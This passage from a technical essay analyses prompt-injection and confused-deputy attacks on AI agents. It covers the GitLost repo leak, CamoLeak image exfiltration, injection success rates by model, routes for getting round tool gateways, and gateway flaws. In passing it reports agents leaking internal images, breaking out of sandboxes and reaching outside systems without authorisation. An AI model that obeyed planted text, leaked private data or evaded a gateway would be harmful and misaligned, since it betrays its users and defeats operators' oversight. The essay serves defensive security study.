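Several developers replied that the researchers had created the problem themselves. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that, by default, an agent's GitHub tools can read the workflow's own repository and public ones. Reading another private repository requires extra authorization, so someone had to create a broader token and give it to the workflow. One critic quoted by MCP Directory pointed out that GitHub's documentation advises users to limit tokens to the repositories they need.

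Press reports also disagreed about the cause of GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treated it as a defect in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributed it to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that attackers could get around with the right wording.

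The critics are right that a narrower token would have stopped the attack. If the token had not covered the private repository, the agent could not have read the file, whatever the issue contained. GitHub had also excluded this situation from its promises. Its *Security Architecture* says that the checks on buffered output do not protect against someone giving a token the wrong permissions when creating it.

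A broad token is not a capability in Hardy's sense, although that document calls tokens "imported capabilities". This token worked on any repository it covered, and the model chose which one to name, so the authority was still ambient.

GitHub's instructions made a broad token easy to create by offering users a choice between specific repositories and "All repositories". The gateway had a separate setting that could restrict the agent to certain repositories even with a broad token, but by default it allowed every repository the token could reach. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, states that this setting can narrow a token's access but never widen it. An organisation that knew to change the default could therefore have blocked the attack at the gateway without replacing the token.

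MCP Directory defends the demonstration by arguing that researchers have to create the conditions they want to test. It says the important question is how many organisations have given a broad token to an agent that also reads public issues. It says some probably have, but gives no count. GitLost therefore shows that a plausible configuration is dangerous, but not how common it is.

Narrowing the token also has limits as a general remedy. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer public bug reports by consulting its private code. The agent could not do this with a token that excluded the private repository. The company wants the agent to share some information from that repository, such as the version in which a bug will be fixed, but not the code itself. A rule that blocked all public comments after a private read would be safe, but it would also stop the agent from answering the reports.

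A commenter on Hacker News, also quoted by MCP Directory, proposed that an agent should have only permissions that the person using it also has. This is close to the rule Willison and Bista discussed. The commenter's rule would have stopped GitLost, but the company in this example could not use it either, because the public cannot read its private code.

### What GitHub changed

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when that article appeared and did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. In the days after the disclosure, MCP Directory found no change to the code and no CVE (an identifier in the standard public catalogue of software flaws).

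Some relevant changes came before the disclosure. In March, GitHub promised controls based on whether a repository was public or private and on an item author's role. The integrity filter, which GitHub had documented by May, covers the author's role. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), published in June, announced that workflows could run on a built-in token. Teams then had fewer long-lived tokens to store, but an agent still needs additional authorization to read other private repositories.

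By late July, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommended GitHub Apps over personal tokens for work across repositories, because the apps have more precise permissions and tokens that renew automatically. GitHub's *Example*, from the same period, describes two main safety mechanisms, one controlling which actions an agent can take and the other controlling which content it sees. As described there, neither mechanism would stop a workflow like Noma's from posting a private file's text in a comment if its settings allow the agent to read the file and add comments.

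### A leak that needed no write

CamoLeak, an earlier flaw in another GitHub product, did receive a CVE. It affected Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers developers' questions about code. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* lists it as CVE-2025-59145, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10. The article's account of the attack comes from the researcher who found the flaw, despite the headline's reference to hackers.

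BeyondMachines' *CamoLeak* reports that hidden instructions on a page could influence Copilot's replies to any user who visited it. Copilot worked with the visitor's access, which might include private repositories, and the attacker could receive the data. Copilot's reply could contain images whose addresses encoded private text. When the visitor's browser loaded the images, the requests carried that text out through GitHub's image service. A rule against contacting unfamiliar websites would not have helped, because GitHub ran that service.

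A gateway that checked only tool calls would have had little reason to block the request, which was to read code that the visitor was allowed to read. The leak happened when the browser displayed the reply, and displaying a reply is not a tool call. To stop it, a gateway would have had to treat the reply as an action that could send data out, and to detect that the image addresses contained text from a private repository.

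By August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by disabling images in Copilot Chat. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) records the same remedy. Disabling images closed this route reliably because it did not depend on recognising a malicious instruction. But planted text can still influence what the assistant writes. The researcher had also led Copilot to recommend a malicious software package, and a developer who followed that advice could be harmed even with images disabled.

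### Demonstrations and real victims

These cases show that attackers could have obtained private data from real products, but not that any did. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed use of GitLost against a real victim as of 7 September.

That absence is only moderately reassuring, because such an attack would look like normal use in access logs, with a valid token making permitted requests. But GitLost leaves a public comment, so somebody would probably have noticed if attackers had used it widely.

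Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that coding agents published internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. This was a confused deputy attack only if outsiders steered the agents. Otherwise, the agents used their access in ways nobody wanted, as the cooking assistant did when it looked up medical records.

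A gateway rule that stopped internal material from reaching public repositories could have prevented both GitLost and the screenshot leak, because it would apply whether or not there was an attacker. This makes the rule attractive to organisations that doubt anyone will ever target them with a planted issue.

### How often models attempt unauthorized actions

These attacks begin when a model acts on planted text. In the 27-model test described earlier, low-cost models attempted the forbidden action about three times as often as flagship models. Mellafe Zuvic also counted a trial as an attempt if the model produced a marker string that proved it had followed the injection.

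Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both low-cost models, made the attempt in every trial, while the flagship GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials. Both groups included models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic classed models as low-cost based on their price and suitability for heavy traffic, but the test does not show which models companies use. The published averages have no confidence intervals, so the gap between the groups describes these 27 models and may not hold for others.

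A separate set of trials shows how much the form of an injection matters. Each model received a crude request for a forbidden action and another request that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Paired trials | Attempts after a crude request | Attempts when presented as part of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 46 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70 | 0% | 57% |
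| Mistral Large | 74 | 3% | 46% |

Someone who tested Gemma with only crude requests would have concluded that it was immune. The increases are too large to be due to chance, but every trial delivered the injection in the same way.

The effect is not universal either. Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America, attempted forbidden actions more often when an English request was presented as part of the task (52%, up from 32%). In Spanish, its rate fell from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic warns that the model may have struggled with the test's format, in which case the low Spanish rate would not show that it resists injection.

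The payout example from earlier comes from a test in a simulated payment service. The researcher used an injection modelled on business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect money. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, which suggests that such an attack does not depend on unusual luck when the model is cheap.

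An attempted action can cause harm only if the credential covers it and the gateway allows it. In GitLost, both conditions held, so the attack succeeded once the model decided to answer the planted request. With a narrower token, the read would have failed even if the model had made the same decision.

The figures can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If a model acts on 8.7% of injections, as GLM-5.2 did, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.913¹⁰, or about 60%. Real tries are not independent, since a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one. But attackers can learn from each refusal, as Noma's researchers did when they varied their wording, and posting another issue on a public repository takes almost no effort.

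## Complete mediation of an agent's actions

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975, three years after Anderson's report, that "every access to every object must be checked for authority," a principle they called complete mediation. The check has to run during startup, fault recovery and maintenance as well as in ordinary use. They were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed.

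Complete mediation requires that every agent action with an effect go through the gateway, and that the tool receive the same request the gateway checked. A mismatch between the two requests is easy to overlook, because the gateway's logs look complete as long as no call has bypassed it.

### What agent frameworks check by default

An agent framework is a natural place for a check because its dispatcher, the code that finds the named tool and runs it, handles every call. Mellafe Zuvic audited particular published versions of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for a check between the model's output and the tool's execution. To count, the check had to evaluate the actual argument values, apply fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, and block the call if the check itself failed.

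None of the products has such a check by default. They all limit which tools the agent can call, and the paper calls this "capability gating". The name is confusing because a list of permitted tools, unlike Hardy's capabilities, doesn't give the agent a reference to a particular account or file.

LangChain lets developers attach callbacks, functions that run when the agent calls a tool, but a callback's return value doesn't block the call. Developers can also add a step in which a person approves each call, but LangChain doesn't include one by default. LlamaIndex pauses for human input only if the tool's author wrote the pause into the tool. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an ordinary error to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions, in addition to the limits of the customer's restricted key.

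The audit covered only public code, so it could not find any further checks that Stripe's remote MCP server may have. Mellafe Zuvic did not test live services or attack production systems, and does not claim that any of the products has a flaw that deserves a CVE. The findings concern defaults, so they don't apply to a company that has added its own check. The paper recommends ScopeGate as the remedy, so Mellafe Zuvic has some interest in the result, but readers can check the findings because the paper identifies the exact versions and the code is public.

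The frameworks' developers could reply that they have no way to know which bank accounts a merchant has verified. Mellafe Zuvic largely accepts this and describes the gap as a documented design choice that leaves the check to whoever builds the agent. Still, a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until its user had supplied a policy. Similarly, once a customer attaches a policy to Amazon's gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

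Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse everything nobody has permitted, because a mistake in the rules then usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains. If the system instead permits everything that isn't forbidden, a mistake lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it.

Amazon's gateway also leaves tools off the list it gives the agent if the rules would always refuse them. The agent can still try to call an unlisted tool, because a model can write any tool name, including one it found in a stranger's document. AWS therefore overstates the protection when it argues that an agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists. The gateway also checks each call when it arrives, which protects Amazon's customers in that case.

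### Actions that never reach the gateway

A company could add a thorough check to its dispatcher and still leave the agent other ways to act. AWS describes its gateway as "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but says in the same article that enforcement applies to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". AWS's product documentation has the same qualification. The gateway can check only the traffic it receives, so the customer has to make sure that all of the agent's actions go through it.

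A gateway on tool calls can miss actions that take any of these routes:

- **A local shell.** An agent that can run commands can start a program that contacts a payment service by itself. If the shell is one of the gateway's tools, the gateway receives the command but not the requests that the program goes on to make.
- **A browser session.** If a browser is already logged in to the payment service, the agent can change the payout account on the service's own settings page. The browser sends that request directly to the service.
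- **Direct network access.** Code that the agent writes can contact a tool's server without going through the gateway. The server will accept the request if it carries a valid credential, and some servers don't require one.
- **Credentials stored elsewhere.** A key in a configuration file, or in the settings of another program, works just as well as the gateway's own key.

Most of these routes are dangerous only in combination. A forgotten payment key is harmless unless the agent can also reach the payment service, where it can do little without a key. A logged-in browser provides both the connection and the credentials. But an agent that has read private data needs only a network connection to leak it, because a stranger's web server will accept data from anyone.

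An agent may also break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that a new Anthropic model does this less than before.

A gateway can also receive every call without blocking any. AWS's customer guide *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends first running new rules in a mode that only logs decisions. This is sensible because it shows whether the rules would block legitimate work, but until someone switches the gateway to enforcement, it will log calls that break the rules and still let them through.

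### When the tool receives a different request

Even when every call goes through the gateway, the gateway might not check what the tool receives. Published fixes to agentgateway, an open-source project hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, show two ways this can happen. Both involve ordinary programming faults that don't depend on how the model behaves.

Many companies have web services that predate MCP, and agentgateway can convert a tool call into a request that such a service understands. One fault arose in this conversion. The gateway uses a description of the service written in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists what each request should contain. It places some argument values in the web address and others in headers, the labelled lines that come before the request body.

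The designers assumed that each value would stay in the place the description assigned to it, but the gateway did not clean the values before inserting them. An argument could therefore alter other parts of the request, for example by adding a parameter or a header. A rule could then approve the arguments as the model wrote them while the service received a request with a different meaning.

NIST's *CVE-2026-29791 Detail* (2026) lists the fault as published on 6 March and fixed in version 0.12.0. It affected only people who used the translation feature, according to GitHub's *Agentgateway is missing parameter sanitization in MCP to OpenAPI conversion* (2026). Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, reports that a researcher known as spacewander found the same fault in four products: agentgateway, Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. Their developers had used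 different programming languages and different software for web requests, so it seems more likely that each team overlooked the same problem than that a shared library had a bug.

Agentgateway now encodes values before putting them in an address, so the service reads any special characters as plain data. It accepts only the headers that the service's description lists, and an argument can't replace an existing header. As with the database flaw that David C contrasts with prompt injection, developers can repair this fault because a web request has definite boundaries between its fields, which software can enforce.

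The other fault concerned long requests. Agentgateway's *Body buffering* explains that, by default, the gateway forwards the body of a request as it arrives instead of first collecting it in memory. To apply a rule that examines the body, the gateway has to hold it in memory. Holding bodies of any length could exhaust that memory, so agentgateway limits how much it holds for a rule.

Guan found that, before version 1.4.0, a rule received only the part of a long body that fitted within the limit. Nothing indicated that the rest was missing, so the rule was applied as if that part were the whole body. The gateway then forwarded the complete body to the tool, so a forbidden value in the unexamined part could reach the tool despite a rule to block it.

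In version 1.4.0, a rule that reads the body gets either the whole body or an error. A separate variable holds only the beginning, for rules that need just that part, such as one that identifies a file's type from its first few bytes.

The repair doesn't protect every rule, because agentgateway's response to the error depends on how the rule is written. Suppose a merchant writes a rule that denies any request containing the stranger's account number. If the body is too long, the gateway can't evaluate the rule, so the request may go through. If the merchant instead requires that the account be on the verified list, the same error leaves the requirement unmet, and the gateway refuses the request. This second form fits Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for permission over exclusion, though they probably weren't thinking of this kind of error. Agentgateway's developers recommend it wherever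 a failed evaluation has to block the request.

Cloudflare's web firewall has a similar limit, but it gives the rule a shortened body with a flag marking it as shortened, and still sends the full body to the website. This is safe if whoever writes the rule remembers to test the flag. A gateway can also reject any request too long to examine and return an error to the sender, as in the default example in Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering*.

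Refusal is the easiest of these to reason about because it gives rule writers nothing extra to remember. It would disrupt a payments agent very little, since a payout change is only a few words long and the merchant could set a low limit. An agent that uploads scanned contracts would constantly exceed the limit, so its operator would have to raise it and pay for the extra memory.

Guan also found that a reused session could pair one route's policy with another route's connection, which is a fault in how the gateway uses its own authority.

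### When the facts change after the check

If there is a delay between approval and execution, the action that takes place can differ from the one the gateway approved, even if the request itself never changes. AWS recommends that a person review actions such as payments and outgoing emails. In its suggested design, the agent's workflow pauses, messages the reviewer, and resumes only after the reviewer answers, which may take hours.

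If an approved call contains a name such as "usual supplier account", someone may edit that record before the workflow resumes, and the money will then go to an account the reviewer never considered. The stored shortcut in the earlier payout example has the same weakness. The payment stays the same if the call contains the full account number, so a gateway can avoid the problem by looking up the name first, showing the reviewer the number, and sending the tool that number instead of the name.

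The rules can also go out of date. Mellafe Zuvic requires ScopeGate's policy to stay fixed for the whole of a conversation so that the model cannot change it. This precaution is reasonable, but it conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results. Suppose the merchant discovers that criminals control one of its verified accounts and removes that account from the list. A conversation that began an hour earlier would still use the old list and approve a payout to the account.

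This hardly matters for short conversations, but when an agent runs for days, the merchant needs a way to withdraw permission immediately, perhaps by ending every open conversation when the list changes. The old policy would then no longer be in force, and the model still could not influence the policy.

### Conditions for complete mediation

A gateway can achieve complete mediation if it alone holds the credentials, the agent has no other network route, and the tools are few and well specified.

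Exclusive credentials let the outside service help with enforcement. If a payment service rejects every request without the merchant's key, and only the gateway has that key, a request that bypasses the gateway will fail. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an older arrangement of this kind, the protected subsystem, in which certain programs have sole access to some data and everyone else must call those programs at fixed entry points. Amazon's design similarly keeps the credentials for outside services on the gateway's side, and AWS allows exactly one authentication setup for each service the gateway can call. GitHub Agentic Workflows also kept its tool credentials in the gateway's container, away from the agent.

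Closing other network routes matters most for leaks, where the receiving server doesn't require a credential. An operator has to test that these routes are closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the Claude models connected, and they gained unauthorized access to real outside systems.

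Gateways need well-specified tools because people write rules in terms of the tools' fields. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that Amazon generates the vocabulary for a gateway's policies from the gateway's list of tools. A rule can limit both the account and the amount of a payout if the payout tool has a separate field for each. But if a tool takes a shell command in a single field, a rule can check only that text, and someone would have to predict from it what the command will do.

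The number of tools matters because each one needs rules. AWS warns that an agent with hundreds of tools is also more likely to choose the wrong one, and offers a search function so that the model considers only a few at a time. The search may help the model choose, but people must still write rules for all the tools.

### A payments agent

The merchant's agent from the earlier examples can come close to meeting all of these conditions.

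The agent's credentials are the easiest part to control. The merchant can issue a new payment key, give it only to the gateway, and cancel the old one. Cancelling the old key is safer than searching for copies of it, because a search may miss some in old configuration files or on a developer's laptop. The merchant should also keep the agent from using any browser logged in to the payment service.

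The agent's application usually needs to contact only the gateway and the company that runs the model, so a firewall can block every other address. The merchant would also have to switch off web search and any other tools that run on the model company's servers, or provide the same functions through the gateway.

Payment tools are usually well specified. A refund has an amount and a destination, and a payout change has an account number. Changes to payout accounts are also rare enough that a person could review every one without much inconvenience.

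Email is harder to control because the agent may need to write to suppliers, and although a rule can limit who receives a message, the message itself is free text. A merchant that wanted stricter limits could give the agent a few templates with blanks for an invoice number and a date. This would work for routine reminders but not for a dispute over a late delivery.

If the merchant does all this, no payment can take place without a check, but the check may still give the wrong result. GitLost succeeded even though the agent's reading and its comment both passed through GitHub's controls. Besides complete mediation, the merchant therefore needs a rule that would refuse a planted payout.

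### An agent with general use of a computer

Some agents operate a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse, typing, and running commands. Such an agent may have only three or four tools, so it could appear to meet the condition about tools more easily than the payments agent does.

But those few tools can do almost anything. A call to click a point on the screen might close a window or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what the screen is showing. A command that runs a script does whatever the script contains, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier. The gateway can therefore receive the same call as the tool and still lack the information needed to predict its effect. To determine that effect, the gateway would have to interpret the screen or analyse the script, and it would then no longer be the small, testable check that Anderson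 wanted.

Credentials are also a problem, because people often want such an agent so that it can use the websites where they are already logged in. A company could move the logins to a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests, which would keep them off the agent's computer. The proxy would need rules for each website's traffic. Websites don't publish that traffic as a list of tools, and they can change it without notice, so this might be practical for two or three important services but not for the whole web.

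The agent also needs broad network access to browse. Limiting it to approved sites reduces the risk, but an attacker can still use an approved site to send out private data, as happened with GitHub's image service in the CamoLeak attack. A gateway on tool calls therefore cannot completely mediate this agent's actions.

A company can get more protection from fewer checks by moving the boundary where it checks the agent's actions. It can put the agent in an isolated container that holds no credentials and whose only network connection is through a gateway. The agent may then run any command inside the container unchecked, because the container holds nothing that a stranger could use the agent to damage. The gateway checks only what enters and leaves the container. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses roughly this design. The design suits programming well because a coding agent can do most of its work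 on a copy of the files.

The copy may be confidential, so the container's exits still need rules against leaks. The agent's finished work also has to leave the container to be useful. If planted text has led the agent to write harmful code, the gateway's rules may let it out as an ordinary file. When a developer later runs that code outside the container, it runs with the developer's authority, and the gateway doesn't check what it does.

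## Tamper-proofness, and the gateway as a confused deputy

If only the gateway holds an agent's credentials, calls that bypass it will fail. But anyone who takes control of the gateway can use all the credentials, so it becomes more important to meet Anderson's requirement that an attacker be unable to alter the check.

The operator has to protect the gateway's code, the policy it applies, and the facts it uses to decide. Suppose a merchant's policy requires the finance director's approval for any new payout account. An attacker could get around this by replacing the gateway's code, deleting the rule, or supplying a false record of the director's approval.

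### Attacks on the gateway's code

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that routes applications' requests to models from many companies. It can also control agents' access to MCP tools. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python software.

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromise exposed a token, and the malicious releases followed. Initial evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

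Both versions had malicious code in the program that runs the gateway. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other machines, and environment variables, where software often stores secrets. It then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were safe because that image was locked to specific versions of its components.

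PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before it quarantined the releases. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The shorter period could explain most of the difference. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so neither figure gives the number of victims. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected about 2,500 organisations, but described this as reconstructed exposure that still needed independent verification.

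Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to its platform for running agents. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key, and the attackers used it to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full permissions, although it only needed a token to propose code changes.

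LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the original restriction anyway.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this time the official pipeline built and signed the malicious release. The official Docker images also contained the malware, which took the keys for model companies' services from the gateway's own database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Wiz also found that someone was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. No affected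 organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared.

Both incidents involved credential theft, with no sign of prompt injection. They still matter to anyone relying on a gateway to stop confused deputy attacks, because code that can read a gateway's secrets from inside its process may also be able to change its decisions. According to Cornelißen, the October malware also installed a backdoor, which could give attackers continuing access to the machine.

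PyPI advises developers to record a checksum for each component they install and to wait a few days before accepting new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both attacks, because the malicious versions were available for only a few hours. Waiting would also delay urgent fixes, such as those to agentgateway, so PyPI recommends an exception for security updates. Checking the signature would not have helped in October, because the signature was genuine.

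### Separating decisions from credentials

In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, blames the scale of the March attack on the way LiteLLM kept long-lived credentials together in one place. Hartman proposes splitting a gateway's work between two components. One decides whether to grant a request but has no access to credentials. The other holds the credentials and issues a temporary one only when it receives a signed approval.

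In Hartman's example, an agent monitors a company's cloud systems, queries a database, files tickets and notifies staff. It requests a temporary credential for each action instead of holding four permanent ones. The credential for reading the cloud metrics lasts 60 seconds and can't be used for anything else.

This would reduce the damage from some attacks on the gateway. An attacker who stole everything from the decision component's memory would find no passwords for the company's services. But an attacker who controlled that component could sign approvals and collect temporary credentials until somebody noticed. An attacker who broke into the other component might not need approvals if that component stored long-lived secrets that outside services would accept directly.

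Temporary credentials also protect less against prompt injection than Hartman suggests, because an agent that has followed a stranger's instruction can request another credential as easily as it requested the first. Whether it gets one depends on the policy, and Hartman's highest-risk category requires a person to approve each request.

### Rules that a model helps to write

An operator can keep an agent from editing the policy by storing it where the agent has no write permission. This protection is incomplete if a model's output can get into the policy by another route.

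Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy may come from a model, directly or indirectly, whether the rules are drafted before the agent starts work or updated while it runs. In the payout example, planted text can change the account number in the agent's call but not the merchant's list of verified accounts. If a model wrote the list, the same text could change both, and the call would pass.

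A model's indirect influence on the gateway is easy to overlook. Suppose the merchant has an agent extract bank details from incoming invoices and adds them to the verified list every night. The gateway's rules don't mention a model, but a stranger's invoice could put an account on the list, and the gateway would then approve payouts to it.

The argument is strongest when the model has read outsiders' text before it writes the rule. It is weaker when the model has read nothing from outsiders and an administrator describes the rule to it, then reviews the result. The model could still make a mistake, as could the administrator, but a stranger would have no obvious way to cause it. Mellafe Zuvic's ban is still easier to audit than a rule that depends on what each model has read. For a payments agent with a few fixed limits, a person can write the whole policy, so the ban adds little work.

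### What formal analysis can catch

Amazon's gateway lets a model draft access rules, a practice Mellafe Zuvic would forbid. An administrator describes in ordinary English which tools an agent may use and when, and the model translates this into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. According to AWS, one check then confirms that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and another converts the rules into mathematical formulas to look for logical errors.

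In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum. The writer meant "or", and because no customer can be both, the rule never permits anything. Another rule allows a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which places no limit on the quantity. Analysis finds such errors without testing every possible order.

It can also compare an old policy with a new one. AWS gives the example of a rule that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. Someone edits the rule to apply only when the quantity exceeds 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive.

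These checks can't determine whether the administrator wanted the rule. If the model writes a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rule refers to a real tool, contains no contradiction and still blocks refunds above $5,000. A rule that permits payouts to the stranger's account would also be consistent. An administrator could add a requirement that payouts go only to listed accounts and have the analysis check the policy against it, but someone would still have to write the requirement and the list correctly.

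Formal analysis can prove what a policy permits, but a person still has to decide whether that was the intention. AWS therefore goes too far when it presents the analysis as giving mathematical certainty that policies will behave as intended. AWS also says its checks significantly improve the accuracy of the generated rules, but gives no figures.

### Progent's changing policies

Amazon's model drafts rules for an administrator in advance. Progent, a research system (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), has a model write a new policy for each task and revise it while the agent works. Progent's designers wanted to cover general assistants, whose tasks are too varied for someone to write all the rules beforehand.

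In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Alice's email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read email and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a planted request to forward the inbox to an outsider. The legitimate request that needs more permission and the malicious one both arrive in emails.

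Progent automatically applies policy updates that add no permissions and sends all others for approval. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise.

Progent classifies each update with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would refuse. For example, if P permits payouts to accounts M and N, a policy that permits only M is a narrowing. A policy that permits M and S is an expansion, even though it also lists two accounts, because P would refuse a payout to S.

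This comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so an attacker can't use planted text to disguise an expansion as a narrowing. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same. But the solver can't determine whether an expansion serves the user. Permission to post Alice's summary and permission to forward the inbox are both expansions, so a person or another system has to approve the first and refuse the second.

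The researchers tested several approval settings on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. The success rates count only attacks that the agent carried out in the simulated services, not calls that Progent blocked.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Model writes one policy at the start, with no updates | 2.5% |
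| Model also updates the policy, and every expansion is approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The solver contributed nothing to the 1.0% result, because in that setting Progent accepted every update whatever the solver found. The result depended on a model writing sensible policies after reading text that might contain an attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver addresses this criticism only if Progent doesn't approve every expansion automatically. In another setting, Progent refused all expansions without asking anyone, and Shi and colleagues found this the most secure of the fully automatic settings. But an agent in that setting can't finish a task like Alice's, which needs more permission partway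 through.

Only 6% of updates were expansions, so review may not take much of a person's time. The zero in the last row still depends on careful reviewers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve updates they should refuse. A request to add a payout account could be especially hard to judge if the stranger has made it look like routine finance work.

Progent also lets people write permanent rules, and a model can't override what those rules forbid. A merchant could write a rule forbidding payouts to unlisted accounts and let a model write the rules for less dangerous tasks, such as searching a calendar. This would answer Mellafe Zuvic's objection for payouts without requiring anyone to anticipate every other task.

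### Facts from outside the model

A gateway can apply a correct rule to false information. In an AWS example, a rule gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't change without invalidating the signature, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call.

Letting the model set the quantity does little harm here, because the quantity describes the order itself. If the model writes 50, the shop receives an order for 50 items. The rule therefore checks the quantity that will be ordered, even if a stranger's text influenced it.

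Other arguments describe facts that the call doesn't determine, such as when an order was placed. A second AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order and takes the order date from the tool's input. If planted text led the model to write a recent date for an old order, the rule would not block the refund. The refund tool might look up the real date and refuse, but then the protection would come from the tool. The gateway could avoid the problem by using the order number to look up the date in the shop's records.

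An agent's account of its own purpose has the same weakness. In Hartman's design, the agent presents a description of its task and a cryptographic identity tied to the environment it runs in. The identity can establish which agent is asking, but the agent writes the description itself, and a model that has followed a stranger's instruction may describe the stranger's task as routine work. A rule that required a plausible reason for each payout would then test how well the model writes reasons.

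A signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may be out of date or may not cover the question at hand. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that OAuth records a user's consent once, while an agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards that the user never pictured. The token therefore doesn't prove that the user who granted access wanted a particular call.

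### A proxy with one identity for many clients

A gateway that serves many clients can itself become a confused deputy, because it holds authority from several parties and must use the right party's authority for each request. Hartman gives an example that did not involve agents. Customers of Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service, give it wide access so that it can scan their systems. In February 2024, two SANS instructors reported that the service could, under certain conditions, disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

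The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes a similar problem in a proxy that connects many MCP clients to one outside service, such as a file store. The service's authorization server might not let new clients register automatically, so the proxy uses one client ID for all the MCP clients. After a user approves the proxy, the authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser to avoid asking for approval again.

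Suppose anyone can register a new MCP client with the proxy. An attacker registers one and persuades the user to follow a link that requests access for that client. The authorization server receives the proxy's usual ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. The attacker's client then gets a token from the proxy and can use the file store as the user.

The attack uses the user's authority. The check correctly confirms that the user has approved the proxy, but it can't distinguish the attacker's client from the user's because both share the proxy's ID. This is close to the problem with Hardy's compiler, which also couldn't tell the operating system whose authority a request relied on. The attack doesn't need a language model, so better training against prompt injection wouldn't stop it.

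The protocol requires such proxies to ask the user for consent separately for each client. The proxy keeps a record of which clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the outside authorization server. Its consent page must show the client's name, the access requested and the address that will receive the credentials. That address must exactly match the one the client registered.

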